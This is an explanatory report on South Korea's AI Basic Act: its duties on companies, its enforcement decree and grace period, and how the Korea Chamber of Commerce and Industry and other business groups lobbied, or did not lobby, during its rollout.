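# The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry and the rollout of South Korea's AI Basic Act

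## What does the AI Basic Act require of companies, and what is KCCI?

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Its full title is the Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of a Foundation for Trust, and many English texts call it the AI Framework Act. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) writes the detailed rules and enforces them. The Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry (KCCI) is a national business association whose members come from every industry and are affected by the Act and its rules.

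Much of the Act is about promoting the AI industry. Articles 13 to 26 deal with matters such as training data, start-ups and data centres, while the main duties on companies are in Articles 31 to 36 (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Park (2026) explains this mix in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, writing that MSIT officials mainly wanted a legal basis for supporting the industry and accepted regulation in exchange for support from civic groups and progressive lawmakers. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is writing as a participant, having advised MSIT against copying the European Union's AI law and later helped to draft proposals for amending the Korean one.

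### Three layers of rules

The Act sets out duties in broad terms, and the enforcement decree, a binding presidential decree, fills in what the Act leaves open. MSIT's five guidelines explain how a company can comply, but they do not bind companies or courts. They cover identifying high-impact AI, the duties that come with it, transparency, safety and impact assessment. MSIT also drafted two ministerial notices with further detail on safety and on operators' duties. BSA, a software industry group that represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, listed both notices in its comments on the drafts.

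The National Assembly left many details to lower-level rules. The decree had to settle how much computing power triggers the safety duty, how large a foreign company must be before it needs a representative in Korea, how companies should label AI output, and whether any other uses count as high-impact. The Assembly left these open partly because it was in a hurry. Park reports that the chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee urged members in December 2024 to pass the bill first and fix any gaps by amendment.

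Each open item was a number, list or definition that could determine whether the rules covered a product, and the government could change it without a vote in the Assembly. Business groups therefore still had these details to lobby over after the Act passed. In October 2025, for instance, BSA asked for labelling rules to exempt minor modifications and for high-impact duties to apply to whole AI systems, not the models inside them. MSIT took formal comments on the draft decree from 12 November to 22 December 2025 and issued the final decree on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect.

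### Who has to comply

The duties fall on "AI business operators", which Article 2 divides into those that develop and provide AI and those that offer products or services using a developer's AI. A company can be both. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a law firm's note on the content industry, lists Naver and OpenAI as developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service built on AI models, as a likely example of the second kind. According to *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), by the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook, the second kind also includes an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer chatbot.

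A company does not become an operator just because its staff use AI internally, for example to summarise documents with a chatbot. Making a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishing it does not make a studio an operator either, because the Act treats the studio as a user.

The Act is hard to apply to a company that buys an AI system and uses it on other people, as a hospital, bank or employer might. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, which predates the decree, interpreted the Act's two kinds of operator as developers and deployers (organisations that use someone else's system). According to Park, MSIT's guideline instead classes the hospital or employer as a "user", the party that the Act protects, and leaves the duties with whoever built or resold the system. Park thinks this protects the wrong party, because the patient or job applicant carries the risk, yet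 only the provision on impact assessment concerns them. Park also doubts that this reading fits the Act's wording. However, the guideline removes most of the burden for a manufacturer that buys AI and never sells it.

### Transparency and safety

Article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI. They must also label generated output as AI-generated and give clear notice when artificial sound, images or video are hard to tell from the real thing. The advance notice can go in a contract, a manual or an on-screen message. Inside a chatbot or a game, a logo or pop-up may be enough to identify the output, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary. Output that leaves the service needs either a visible label or a machine-readable watermark with at least one visible or audible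 notice, but a deepfake must carry a label that people can recognise. The main exceptions, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), are products whose use of AI is already obvious and AI used only for the operator's internal work.

The safety duty in Article 32 applies only to systems that meet all three of these tests: training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), the system uses state-of-the-art technology, and it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and send MSIT the results. Park writes that no Korean model reached the computing threshold in early 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took five times the threshold and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 nearly four times.

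Article 36 requires foreign operators with no office in Korea to appoint a domestic representative if, in the previous year, they had total revenue of at least KRW 1 trillion, AI revenue of at least KRW 10 billion, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

### The high-impact test

High-impact AI carries the most detailed duties, and a company has to work out for itself whether it provides any.

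It starts with the area in which the AI does its work. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the ten areas listed in Article 2:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
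- judgments that weigh heavily on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and lending
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

The decree can add other areas. The area depends on what the AI is used for, not on the company's industry. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a column on the test, the lawyer Lee Keun-woo (2026) gives the example of a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI, which falls under hiring. Since the Act names hiring and lending only as examples, Lee expects that promotions, staff appraisals and insurance underwriting could also be covered.

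MSIT's guideline requires a serious impact as well as a listed area. Seriousness depends on the scope and gravity of the risk, how often harm might occur, the consequences of a malfunction, and how much a person actually intervenes. This requirement narrows the category considerably. According to Park's summary, the covered uses include fully automated hiring, fully automated supply of power or drinking water, certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects, and self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which need no human driver in set conditions. MSIT acknowledged in January 2026 that few existing uses apart from such cars met the definition.

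Article 33 requires the operator to do this review before providing the product. Lee Keun-woo stresses that a company should write down its reasons even when the answer is no, because otherwise it cannot prove that it did the review. A company that is still unsure can apply online to MSIT for confirmation, submitting a description of the product and an outline of the training data. MSIT may consult an expert committee. The answer can take a long time, so a company has to allow for the wait in its launch schedule. A help desk offers free advice in the meantime but does not decide the question.

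### An example from hiring

Lee Keun-woo compares two tools that a software vendor might sell to an employer. One corrects typing errors in applications, and the other scores and ranks the applicants. Both clearly work in the hiring area, so any difference in how they are treated depends on the second step.

If the spelling tool misses a mistake, a recruiter will see it. The vendor can record why the tool is not high-impact and do nothing further, although the transparency duty may still apply if the tool uses generative AI. Good candidates may be screened out before anyone reads their applications if the ranking tool fails.

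But a recruiter may make the final decision after seeing the ranking. Lee Keun-woo argues that if the recruiter simply copies the ranking, listing a human approver is unlikely to take the tool out of the high-impact category, and a screen with only an approve button may become evidence that the review was a formality. The guideline's emphasis on fully automated hiring suggests that the tool may fall outside the category if the recruiter reads the applications and often overrules the ranking. The vendor has to classify the tool before selling it, but the answer depends on how the customer's staff use it afterward, which helps explain why companies complained about vague definitions.

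If the ranking tool counts as high-impact, Article 34 applies. The vendor must run a risk management plan and be able to explain, as far as is technically feasible, a score, the main criteria behind it and the data used to train the tool. It must also have a plan to protect users, assign people to oversee the system, and keep records of all this, for five years according to Shin & Kim. It must post the main points at its premises or on its website, with the name and contact details of whoever supervises the system, but may leave out trade secrets. Under Article 35, the vendor should also try to assess the tool's effect on basic rights. It has an incentive to do so because public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

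Under MSIT's interpretation, the employer has none of these obligations. The vendor gives advance notice to the employer, which counts as the "user", not to the applicants. Lee Keun-woo still advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and supporting documents.

### Fines

The maximum administrative fine is KRW 30 million (about USD 20,000). According to the law firm BKL, Article 43(1) sets this amount and three grounds for a fine: failing to notify users in advance, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, and failing to comply with a corrective order from MSIT. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the same three grounds.

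For other breaches, such as leaving AI output unlabelled or ignoring Article 34 duties, MSIT can demand records, inspect the premises and order the company to correct the problem. It can impose a fine only if the company disobeys the order. A vendor with no risk management plan for its ranking tool would therefore receive an order first, while one that never told the employer that the tool ran on high-impact AI could be fined immediately. MSIT is generally holding back investigations and fines during a grace period of at least a year. The fine is trivial for a large company, which would be hurt far more by an order to suspend a service.

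### KCCI and whom it represents

KCCI traces its origins to a Seoul merchants' chamber of 1884. According to KCCI's *History*, the Chamber of Commerce and Industry Act followed in 1952, and in 1953 KCCI became a public juristic person, a body with legal personality under public law.

KCCI's *Membership* explains that a business automatically becomes a member of its local chamber once its half-yearly sales pass a legal threshold: KRW 17 billion in Seoul, 5 billion in six other large cities and 2.5 billion elsewhere. Smaller companies can join voluntarily. The 73 local chambers are the regular members of KCCI, and industry associations can join as special members. *Membership* gives a total of about 180,000 members, with 105 special members at the national level, whereas KCCI's *Who We Are* gives more than 200,000 businesses and over 700 associations. These members have different interests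 in the AI Basic Act. For example, a member that sells hiring software must meet the Act's duties for high-impact AI, while a member that only buys the software largely does not have to, on MSIT's reading.

KCCI lobbies the government and also does work for it. It and the Office for Government Policy Coordination run a bureau that collects companies' complaints about regulation. KCCI also handles applications to the regulatory sandbox, a scheme that relaxes rules to let companies try new products. Its research arm favours laws that permit whatever they do not expressly forbid, and prefers checks after the fact to checks beforehand. An earlier AI bill contained a similar principle of allowing first and regulating later, but the Assembly removed it after civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected. The review before launch in Article 33 conflicts with KCCI's general preference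 for later checks.

KCCI's chair, Chey Tae-won, also chairs SK Group, one of the country's largest conglomerates. Within the group, SK hynix makes high-bandwidth memory for AI processors, which brings no duties under the Act. SK Telecom develops language models and runs an AI assistant, so the Act regulates it as an AI business operator. Chey therefore speaks for Korean business in general while leading a group that the Act regulates directly.

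KCCI (대한상공회의소, or 대한상의) is separate from the Federation of Korean Industries (한국경제인협회, or 한경협), though people often confuse the two. The Federation, which took its present Korean name in 2023, is a voluntary association in which large companies have most of the influence. It runs its own surveys and makes its own proposals to the government, so neither body's demands are evidence of what the other wanted.

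## What did KCCI ask for, and what evidence did it offer?

There is no known KCCI survey or submission on the AI Basic Act from the thirteen months between its passage and its entry into force, and no known KCCI request from that period about a grace period, the enforcement decree, the definition of high-impact AI or the cost of compliance. Such material may still exist, since newspapers cover only some of what KCCI publishes. KCCI's known statements on AI from 2025 are mostly about getting more companies to use it, and about the money, electricity and skilled workers this would take. The documented demands for a delay and for clearer rules came from other groups, most of which represent companies that sell AI.

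### KCCI's requests in 2025

In May 2025, KCCI and four other business associations, including the Federation of Korean Industries, gave the presidential candidates a 269-page booklet of 100 proposals. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Policy Proposals for the Next Administration Delivered to Presidential Candidates*, the associations made national AI capability a priority and called the next three to four years a "golden time", or critical window, for Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. They wanted a strategy that linked energy, data and talent to infrastructure, models and the use of AI in business. The newspaper reports no request about the AI Basic Act, though a booklet of that length may well discuss it.

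The following month, KCCI's research arm, the Sustainable Growth Initiative (SGI), made an economic case for adopting AI. It compared companies that had adopted AI with those that had not, using government statistics for 2017 to 2023. Adopters gained an average of 4% in sales and 7.6% in value added, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-Adopting Companies See 4% Sales and 7.6% Added Value Growth*, though the effect on productivity was unclear. SGI asked for infrastructure, specialised AI hubs and training. In July, Chey Tae-won, KCCI's chair, said that the government had to create a market for AI and that Korea needed 20,000 AI start-ups.

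KCCI made its most detailed requests to the National Assembly on 16 October 2025, a month after MSIT published its plans for the decree. It listed 30 bills it wanted passed. On AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KCCI Urges Swift Passage of Semiconductor and AI Support Bills* (2025), it asked for tax support, more power and more cooling water for data centres, and for policies to train specialists. The list included an "AI Support Act", which is separate from the AI Basic Act that the Assembly had passed ten months earlier.

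In October, KCCI complained that the offence of breach of trust was so vague and broad that managers faced criminal charges for business decisions that turned out badly. It also wanted the Assembly to analyse the impact of members' bills before passing them. Technology groups were making a similar complaint about high-impact AI at the time, but The Asia Business Daily does not report that KCCI extended its complaint to the AI Basic Act.

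A speaker at an event in KCCI's building in Seoul on 4 March 2025 called for self-regulation of AI based on trust, in place of one-sided regulation, but was giving a personal opinion. The Asia Business Daily's *How to View AI Data Training* identifies the speaker as Jang Jun-young, who heads the AI centre at the law firm Sejong (Shin & Kim in English). Jang also told the audience that the Act put support for industry ahead of regulation.

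### The November survey of manufacturers

KCCI's main survey evidence on AI from this period appeared on 18 November 2025, six days after MSIT opened formal comments on the draft decree. KCCI had surveyed 504 manufacturers about adopting AI. In The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Obstacles Hindering AI Transformation in Manufacturing*, the main results are:

- 82.3% did not use AI in management. The adoption rate was 49.2% among large companies and 4.2% among small and medium-sized ones.
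- 73.6% called the cost of investing in AI burdensome.
- 80.7% had no AI specialists.
- 60.6% expected AI to have little effect on their business.

These figures are about the cost of buying and running AI, not the cost of complying with the Act. None of the reported questions was about the Act.

Most of the respondents would also have had no duties under the Act. A manufacturer that does not use AI has nothing to label or assess, and, as Lee Kwang-wook notes, using AI only internally does not make a company an operator. A manufacturer that sells products containing AI, such as self-driving cars, could be an operator. The reported results do not separate such companies from the rest, so they cannot show how the Act would affect them.

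The survey also probably overstates how common AI is among Korean manufacturers. If the small and large companies together made up the whole sample, the adoption rates imply that roughly 30% of respondents were large, a much higher share than in the sector as a whole. SGI's June report put adoption in manufacturing at only 4%.

The cost figure mainly measures what companies expected. If all 504 answered both questions, at least three quarters of those that called AI investment burdensome had not adopted AI. Concern about cost may still be why they had not. Going by the newspaper's report of the study, though, KCCI did not publish how many won a typical company had spent.

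KCCI concluded that the government should adapt its support to how far each company had got with AI, offering beginners consulting, technical help and on-site training. For companies already using AI heavily, it favoured "an approach without restrictions on usage". In context, this seems to refer to how companies may use government support, not to lifting the Act's duties. Lee Jong-myung, who heads KCCI's industrial innovation division, also called for a "mega sandbox" that would combine strong support with "bold regulatory innovation". Of KCCI's known statements from the period, this comes closest to a request about AI rules, but Lee did not say which rules should be relaxed.

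KCCI and the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade published an earlier survey with similar aims in August 2024, four months before the Assembly passed the Act. The Asia Business Daily's *Only 30% of Companies Use AI* reports that 78% of the 500 companies surveyed considered AI necessary, but only about three in ten were using it properly.

### Demands for more time

The Korea Internet Corporations Association, a trade body for internet companies, objected to the Act within days of the Assembly's vote. On 31 December 2024 its research institute published a paper titled "Promotion Laws That Block Industry". According to the Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*, the paper's main objections were that the definition of high-impact AI was vague and that the Act would impose heavy administrative and financial burdens.

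The association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, raised these objections at a National Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025. The industry wanted a grace period of two to three years, gradual regulation, and a decree that stated clearly whom it covered, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. It also worried about watermarks and MSIT's investigative powers. The internet companies and the coalition that included KCCI both described the next few years as a golden time for Korean AI. The companies took this as a reason to delay regulation, while the coalition used it in May to argue for a national strategy on energy, data and talent.

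Some AI companies had wanted the Act sooner. In December 2024, Kim Dong-hwan, chief executive of the AI start-up FortyTwoMaru, said it was right to pass it quickly and settle copyright and other questions afterwards. *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*, the Asia Business Daily article that reports his comment, describes the industry as welcoming an end to uncertainty. A company could reasonably have supported the Act to end uncertainty and then objected a year later when the details were still unsettled.

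By the summer of 2025 a delay looked likely. Yoo (2025) reported in *Grace period in South Korea AI law may only have limited impact* that businesses welcomed the prospect, but many still worried about legal costs and wanted clearer rules and earlier guidance. The Asia Business Daily reported that Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports Korean start-ups, argued in December that deferring investigations or setting small fines would not remove the regulatory risk. This is a strong objection to relying on a grace period alone, because a start-up launching a product in early 2026 still had to decide whether the product was high-impact and how to label its output, and a later interpretation by MSIT could force a redesign.

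### Demands for clearer rules

Startup Alliance also asked for changes to the rules on high-impact AI, and for labelling duties that varied by media type and risk level. It wanted the computing threshold for the safety duty to apply to the AI model. This would presumably benefit a start-up that builds a service on another company's model, since the computing used to train the model would be attributed to the model's developer.

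Foreign technology companies focused on the wording of the decree. BSA (2025) wrote to MSIT on 21 March, while officials were still drafting it, and called the Act an important foundation for the government's aim of making Korea a leading AI power by 2027. In its October submission, BSA reported industry fears that the duties on operators would hold back innovation and investment. It wrote again on 22 December, the last day for formal comments, repeating its earlier positions and responding to duties MSIT had added to the draft.

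In comments submitted in October, the Computer & Communications Industry Association in Washington (CCIA, 2025) expressed "serious concerns" about transparency, impact assessment and the process for deciding which systems were high-impact. Its most consequential request was about who should carry the duties. CCIA objected that the Act and the draft decree used "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently, and it wanted MSIT to distinguish clearly between developers, who build and supply a system, and deployers, who integrate it into a service for end users. It also wanted "user" to mean the person who finally receives the product or service, not a company that integrates AI into its own service.

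This change could have put some AI suppliers and their business customers on opposite sides. Under the interpretation in MSIT's guideline, an employer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants is a "user" with no duties. If the employer counted as a deployer, it might have to share the vendor's duties. KCCI has members on both sides, so it would have had difficulty supporting CCIA's request without harming some of them. That may be one reason it appears not to have commented on the decree, though it has not said so.

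### Evidence on compliance costs

In December 2025, Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI companies and found that only 2% were preparing a response plan. Newspapers repeated this figure more often than any other before the Act took effect. Startup Alliance discussed the result on 6 January 2026 at a National Assembly roundtable held with Democratic Party member Hwang Jeong-a. The Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World’s First AI Framework Act* attributed the concern to rules that were not specific or predictable enough.

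The sample was far more relevant to the Act than KCCI's sample of manufacturers, since a company that sells AI products is likely to be an operator. But 2% of 101 is only two companies, so even if the sample was random, the true share could have been as high as about 7%. That would still be very low, so the finding of poor preparation is plausible.

It is less clear whether the low figure means that most start-ups were heading for a violation. Financial News (2026) made it sound that way by restating the figure as 98% of AI start-ups having no practical response system, but many may have needed to do little to comply. A start-up whose chatbot is plainly not high-impact mainly has to give notice that it uses AI and label the output, which it could do without a formal plan. Companies also had reasons to wait. MSIT had announced in September that it would defer fines for at least a year, according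 to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, and the decree was still a draft when Startup Alliance ran the survey.

The 2% figure, which measures preparation, also doesn't show how much compliance would cost, because a company with no plan might face a large bill or almost none. The more direct evidence of cost was anecdotal. In The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, an unnamed industry official said that most start-ups had no in-house lawyers and that those taking the Act seriously were busy consulting law firms. That advice is a real cost, and probably a heavier burden for small companies, because the legal question is much the same whatever the company's size. The official did not say how much the advice cost.

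Critics outside Korean industry based their objections on the design of the rules. Kim Se-jin and Hodan Omaar, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, praised the Act's provisions on data, training and industrial clusters. In *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), they argued that the computing threshold, labelling rules and high-impact designation would add paperwork without making companies more accountable. Their argument gives a reason to expect wasted effort, but it depends on how much work the final decree and guidelines would require. None of the business groups that lobbied on the Act appears to have published a measured estimate of that work, in staff hours or won.

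### How KCCI's position differed

KCCI emphasized support more than the technology groups did, but its requests were similar to those of another general business association, the Federation of Korean Industries. On 17 October 2025, the day after KCCI published its list of bills, the federation gave the National AI Strategy Committee 23 recommendations. It too wanted tax and administrative measures to help the private sector expand AI, according to MLex's *Group of top South Korean firms calls for more incentives* (2025).

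KCCI's more distinctive contribution was its evidence about companies that had not yet adopted AI, especially small manufacturers. These companies were largely absent from the debate over the decree because few of its duties would apply to them. A shortage of money and specialists was a more immediate problem for them than the definition of high-impact AI.

Chey later raised the subject of predictable rules on 1 July 2026, more than five months after the Act took effect. At a meeting with the Speaker of the National Assembly, Chey called unpredictability the hardest thing for companies, as inews24's *기업이 가장 어려운 건 예측 불가능성* (2026) reports.

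## How did MSIT respond to the demands?

MSIT gave companies more time and help and interpreted the Act narrowly, but it dropped none of the main duties. It could not remove what the National Assembly had written into the Act, so it could only decide how to define the duties and how strictly to enforce them. In September 2025 it promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and by January 2026 it had extended that promise to investigations.

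### From the first draft to the final decree

In April 2025, MSIT indicated that it might use the decree to soften Article 40, which covers fact-finding investigations. The industry feared that a single investigation could cripple a start-up, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. MSIT was then aiming to finish the decree by the end of June. It did not produce a first draft, which had 34 provisions, until 8 September, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee's 2026 analysis for the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington.

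MSIT presented the September draft to the National AI Strategy Committee, a presidential body. The ministry proposed a guidance period in which officials would respond to violations with corrective orders and advice before imposing any fine, but it had not decided how long this would last. An MSIT official said a task force of more than 80 private-sector experts had helped prepare the rules and the ministry had gathered opinions at 74 meetings, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*.

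On 17 September MSIT set a minimum grace period of one year. The Asia Business Daily reported that at that stage the grace period covered only fines, so MSIT could still investigate companies and issue corrective orders. MSIT also listed cases in which it could skip an investigation: when it already had sufficient evidence, or when someone had complained for personal gain or to obstruct officials. The exception for complaints could protect a company from a malicious competitor, but the one for evidence does little for companies, since a company that MSIT can already prove to be in breach avoids only the inspection.

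Investigations came up again on 29 October, at a National Assembly audit of MSIT. Hwang Jeong-a, the Democratic Party member who later hosted Startup Alliance's roundtable, asked for ventures and start-ups to get a grace period of about three years from both investigations and fines. Hwang cited an analysis by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister of science and ICT, acknowledged that start-ups felt significant pressure over investigations and said MSIT was considering a grace period for those too, according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon*.

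The formal draft followed on 12 November, and MSIT took comments until 22 December. In the accompanying press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, MSIT still promised relief only from fines and was still collecting opinions on how the grace period should work and how long it should last. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea unveils draft AI decree, plans to suspend fines*, noted that the draft kept its other regulatory provisions despite the industry's requests.

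The November draft did reduce some of the work for companies. MSIT would normally have 30 days to tell a company whether its product was high-impact, and could extend this once by another 30 days if it gave written reasons. A company offering a service built on another firm's AI would count as meeting the high-impact duties if the developer had already met them, which could save start-ups a good deal of effort. Similar steps taken under another law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act, would also count.

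MSIT confirmed the final decree on 21 January 2026. Its terms now included a grace period of at least one year for investigations as well as fines, according to *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026). MSIT also appears to have narrowed one rule for foreign companies. Under the November draft, a foreign operator could have to appoint a domestic representative if it received a request for data after an incident with an AI service. In the final version, as the International Trade Administration summarises it, the equivalent trigger is a fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order.

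### How the grace period works

MSIT said in November that the grace period would last "at least one year", and it kept that minimum in January. The period can therefore end no earlier than 22 January 2027, and MSIT can extend it. In July 2026 Seungmin Helen Lee still treated an extension as an open question. The law firm Cooley and Kabar's news agency report *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe use* give the length as one year. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, calls it "multi-year" but also notes that MSIT had not yet fixed the duration.

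According to Shin & Kim, the suspension covers corrective orders as well as investigations and fines. That makes practical sense, because MSIT would usually need to investigate before it could tell a company what to correct. It also makes the January terms much more generous than the September plan, under which companies faced no fines but MSIT could still inspect their premises and order them to suspend a service.

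The exception is for serious social harm. The International Trade Administration gives loss of life and human-rights violations as examples. These examples leave MSIT a lot of discretion, particularly over human rights, which both a biased hiring tool and an illegal surveillance system could violate.

The duties in Articles 31 to 36 have applied since 22 January 2026, and MSIT's promise not to use some of its powers does not change them. The list of the draft decree's main provisions attached to MSIT's November release does not include the grace period, which suggests that the period is an enforcement policy rather than a rule in the decree. MSIT also did not promise in that release to overlook breaches from 2026 once the period ends.

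If the vendor of the tool that ranks job applicants ignores its duties, MSIT will probably do nothing in 2026. But if the tool turns out to reject women systematically, MSIT might well treat the case as an exception and investigate, because its November release used sex discrimination against job seekers as an example of harm to basic rights. The vendor would then have no records to show.

Min quotes MSIT documents from September in which the ministry aimed for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". That phrase fairly describes the risk of punishment for a company whose product causes no serious harm, but it is a poor guide to what the company has to do, especially if the company is designing a product it will still be selling in 2027.

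A grace period also had a practical advantage over postponing the Act, because MSIT could hold back its own investigations and fines without a vote in the Assembly. At least one lawmaker proposed a delay until January 2029, according to Seungmin Helen Lee, but that would have required the Assembly to amend the Act.

### The support desk and the guidelines

MSIT had planned an "integrated guidance support center" since November. It opened on 22 January 2026 as the AI Basic Act support desk, inside the Korea AI Software Industry Association (KOSA), a trade body for software companies. The desk gives confidential legal and technical advice, and MSIT planned to distribute a casebook, according to Asia Business Daily's *On Day One of the AI Basic Law, 'On-Site Support' Begins*. MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026) reports that the desk's staff include experts from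 two public bodies, the AI Safety Institute and the National Information Society Agency.

The desk aims to answer general questions within three days and those needing detailed legal review within 14 days, according to Kabar. For a start-up without a lawyer, this is better than paying a law firm to interpret an unfinished decree. Confidentiality also matters, because a company may worry that describing a doubtful product to the desk will draw MSIT's attention to it. MSIT also planned a budget to help companies pay for verification, certification and impact assessments, along with expert consulting on transparency and high-impact AI.

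Companies could read drafts of the two notices and five guidelines from September 2025. MSIT planned to finish the guidelines by the end of the year but released the final versions only in January 2026. It accepted comments on the whole package until 21 January, the day it issued the decree, so the last comments probably came too late to affect the decree. A company launching a product that month had very little time to check its plans against the final text.

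The rules were also still incomplete at that point. MSIT announced a task force to start reviewing the Act and its guidelines in February 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry*. The notice on how to meet the safety duty was still a draft in August, when BSA asked MSIT to hold it back until the wider revision was complete. In September the government began revising the guidelines on identifying high-impact AI and on operators' duties. It aimed to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If MSIT ends the grace period after exactly a year, companies could face enforcement just as the criteria change, or before they do.

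### Which demands MSIT met

The table covers the main documented demands about the Act's rules and their enforcement.

| Demand | MSIT's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A grace period of two to three years (industry, at the Assembly hearing of February 2025) | At least one year without fines, announced on 17 September 2025 | Partly met |
| Relief from investigations (industry, February 2025; Hwang, October 2025) | Limited exceptions on 17 September 2025; general suspension for at least a year, confirmed on 21 January 2026 | Partly met |
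| A clearer definition of high-impact AI (Korea Internet Corporations Association, December 2024; CCIA, October 2025) | Criteria and a 30-day confirmation procedure in the draft of 12 November 2025; final guideline in January 2026 | Partly met |
| Earlier guidance (businesses, summer 2025) | Draft guidelines on 17 September 2025; final versions and a support desk in January 2026 | Partly met |
| Labelling duties that vary by media type and risk (Startup Alliance, December 2025) | Looser rules inside a service and stricter ones for exported output and deepfakes, January 2026 | Partly met |
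| "User" to mean the final recipient of a service (CCIA, October 2025) | Hospitals and employers that use AI on other people still count as users, January 2026 guideline | Refused |

KCCI is not in the table because it made no known request on any of these points before the Act took effect. No known MSIT document or statement by an MSIT official about the Act mentions KCCI. In its November release, MSIT credited industry, civic groups, experts and other ministries, but named no organisation outside government. KCCI may still have taken part in the consultation, since the reports on the task force and its 74 meetings do not list the attendees.

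The order of events also makes it hard to credit KCCI with the concession on fines. MSIT proposed the guidance period on 8 September 2025 and set the one-year minimum on 17 September. KCCI sent the Assembly its list of bills on 16 October and did not call for "bold regulatory innovation" until 18 November. MSIT made its decision on investigations later, between 29 October and 21 January, so KCCI spoke before that was settled. But Bae had already said in October that MSIT was considering the change, citing the worries of start-ups, whereas KCCI's November survey was about manufacturers.

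Internet companies, start-ups and at least one lawmaker had all asked for more time, so neither the timing of a request nor its similarity to the outcome shows that it influenced MSIT. Seungmin Helen Lee attributes the grace period to pressure for a delay and to delays in applying the European Union's AI law. The exchange between Hwang and Bae is better evidence of influence than most because a minister was publicly answering a particular request, though MSIT may already have been discussing the idea.

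### The objection that the rules were too weak

Companies complained of a burden, while civil society groups called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent". Sangeun Lee (2025) describes three objections in *S. Korea*, an article from the business newspaper Hankyung.

The groups thought the draft defined high-impact AI too narrowly. MSIT had added no areas to the ten in the Act, and it counted an impact as serious only in a few specific cases. In August 2025, Hyundai Steel caused controversy by deploying robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, and critics saw the robots as a way to monitor workers. The high-impact duties would probably not apply to such a system, because the draft rules generally excluded surveillance technology that posed no direct danger to life or physical safety.

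Like Park, the groups objected to MSIT treating hospitals, employers and banks as users. They also criticised the delay in fines. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, pointed out that the Korean Act bans no uses of AI, while the European Union bans some, including emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

MSIT is not known to have replied directly to these groups, but it did explain its general approach. In its November release, it wrote that it had put promotion ahead of regulation, in view of international rules and the growth of the domestic AI industry, and had kept requirements to the necessary minimum. Bae linked the decree to the goal of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. In September, an MSIT official described the rules to The Asia Business Daily as a guide to help the industry adapt, not a means of punishing it.

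MSIT also wanted to avoid regulating the same conduct twice. It consulted the bodies responsible for medicines, finance, nuclear safety, trade and personal data, and agreed to treat compliance with their laws as meeting the same duties under the Act. Avoiding duplication is a good reason for light rules where another law already deals with the harm. For example, the AI Basic Act would only require a label on sexual deepfakes, but Seungmin Helen Lee notes that under a separate law, making them with intent to distribute carries up to five years in prison.

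MSIT's response is weaker on workplace monitoring and employers' use of hiring tools. MSIT did not identify a law that would require an employer to give an applicant an explanation. Min expects meaningful oversight of AI to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, whose regulator has stronger powers, but the act would help mainly with complaints about personal data.

The Act's transparency duty applies to any operator offering a generative AI service, with few exceptions, so the charge that the Act as a whole imposes almost no regulation goes too far. The charge is much closer to the truth for high-impact AI, because MSIT itself admitted that few existing uses apart from highly automated cars met the definition.

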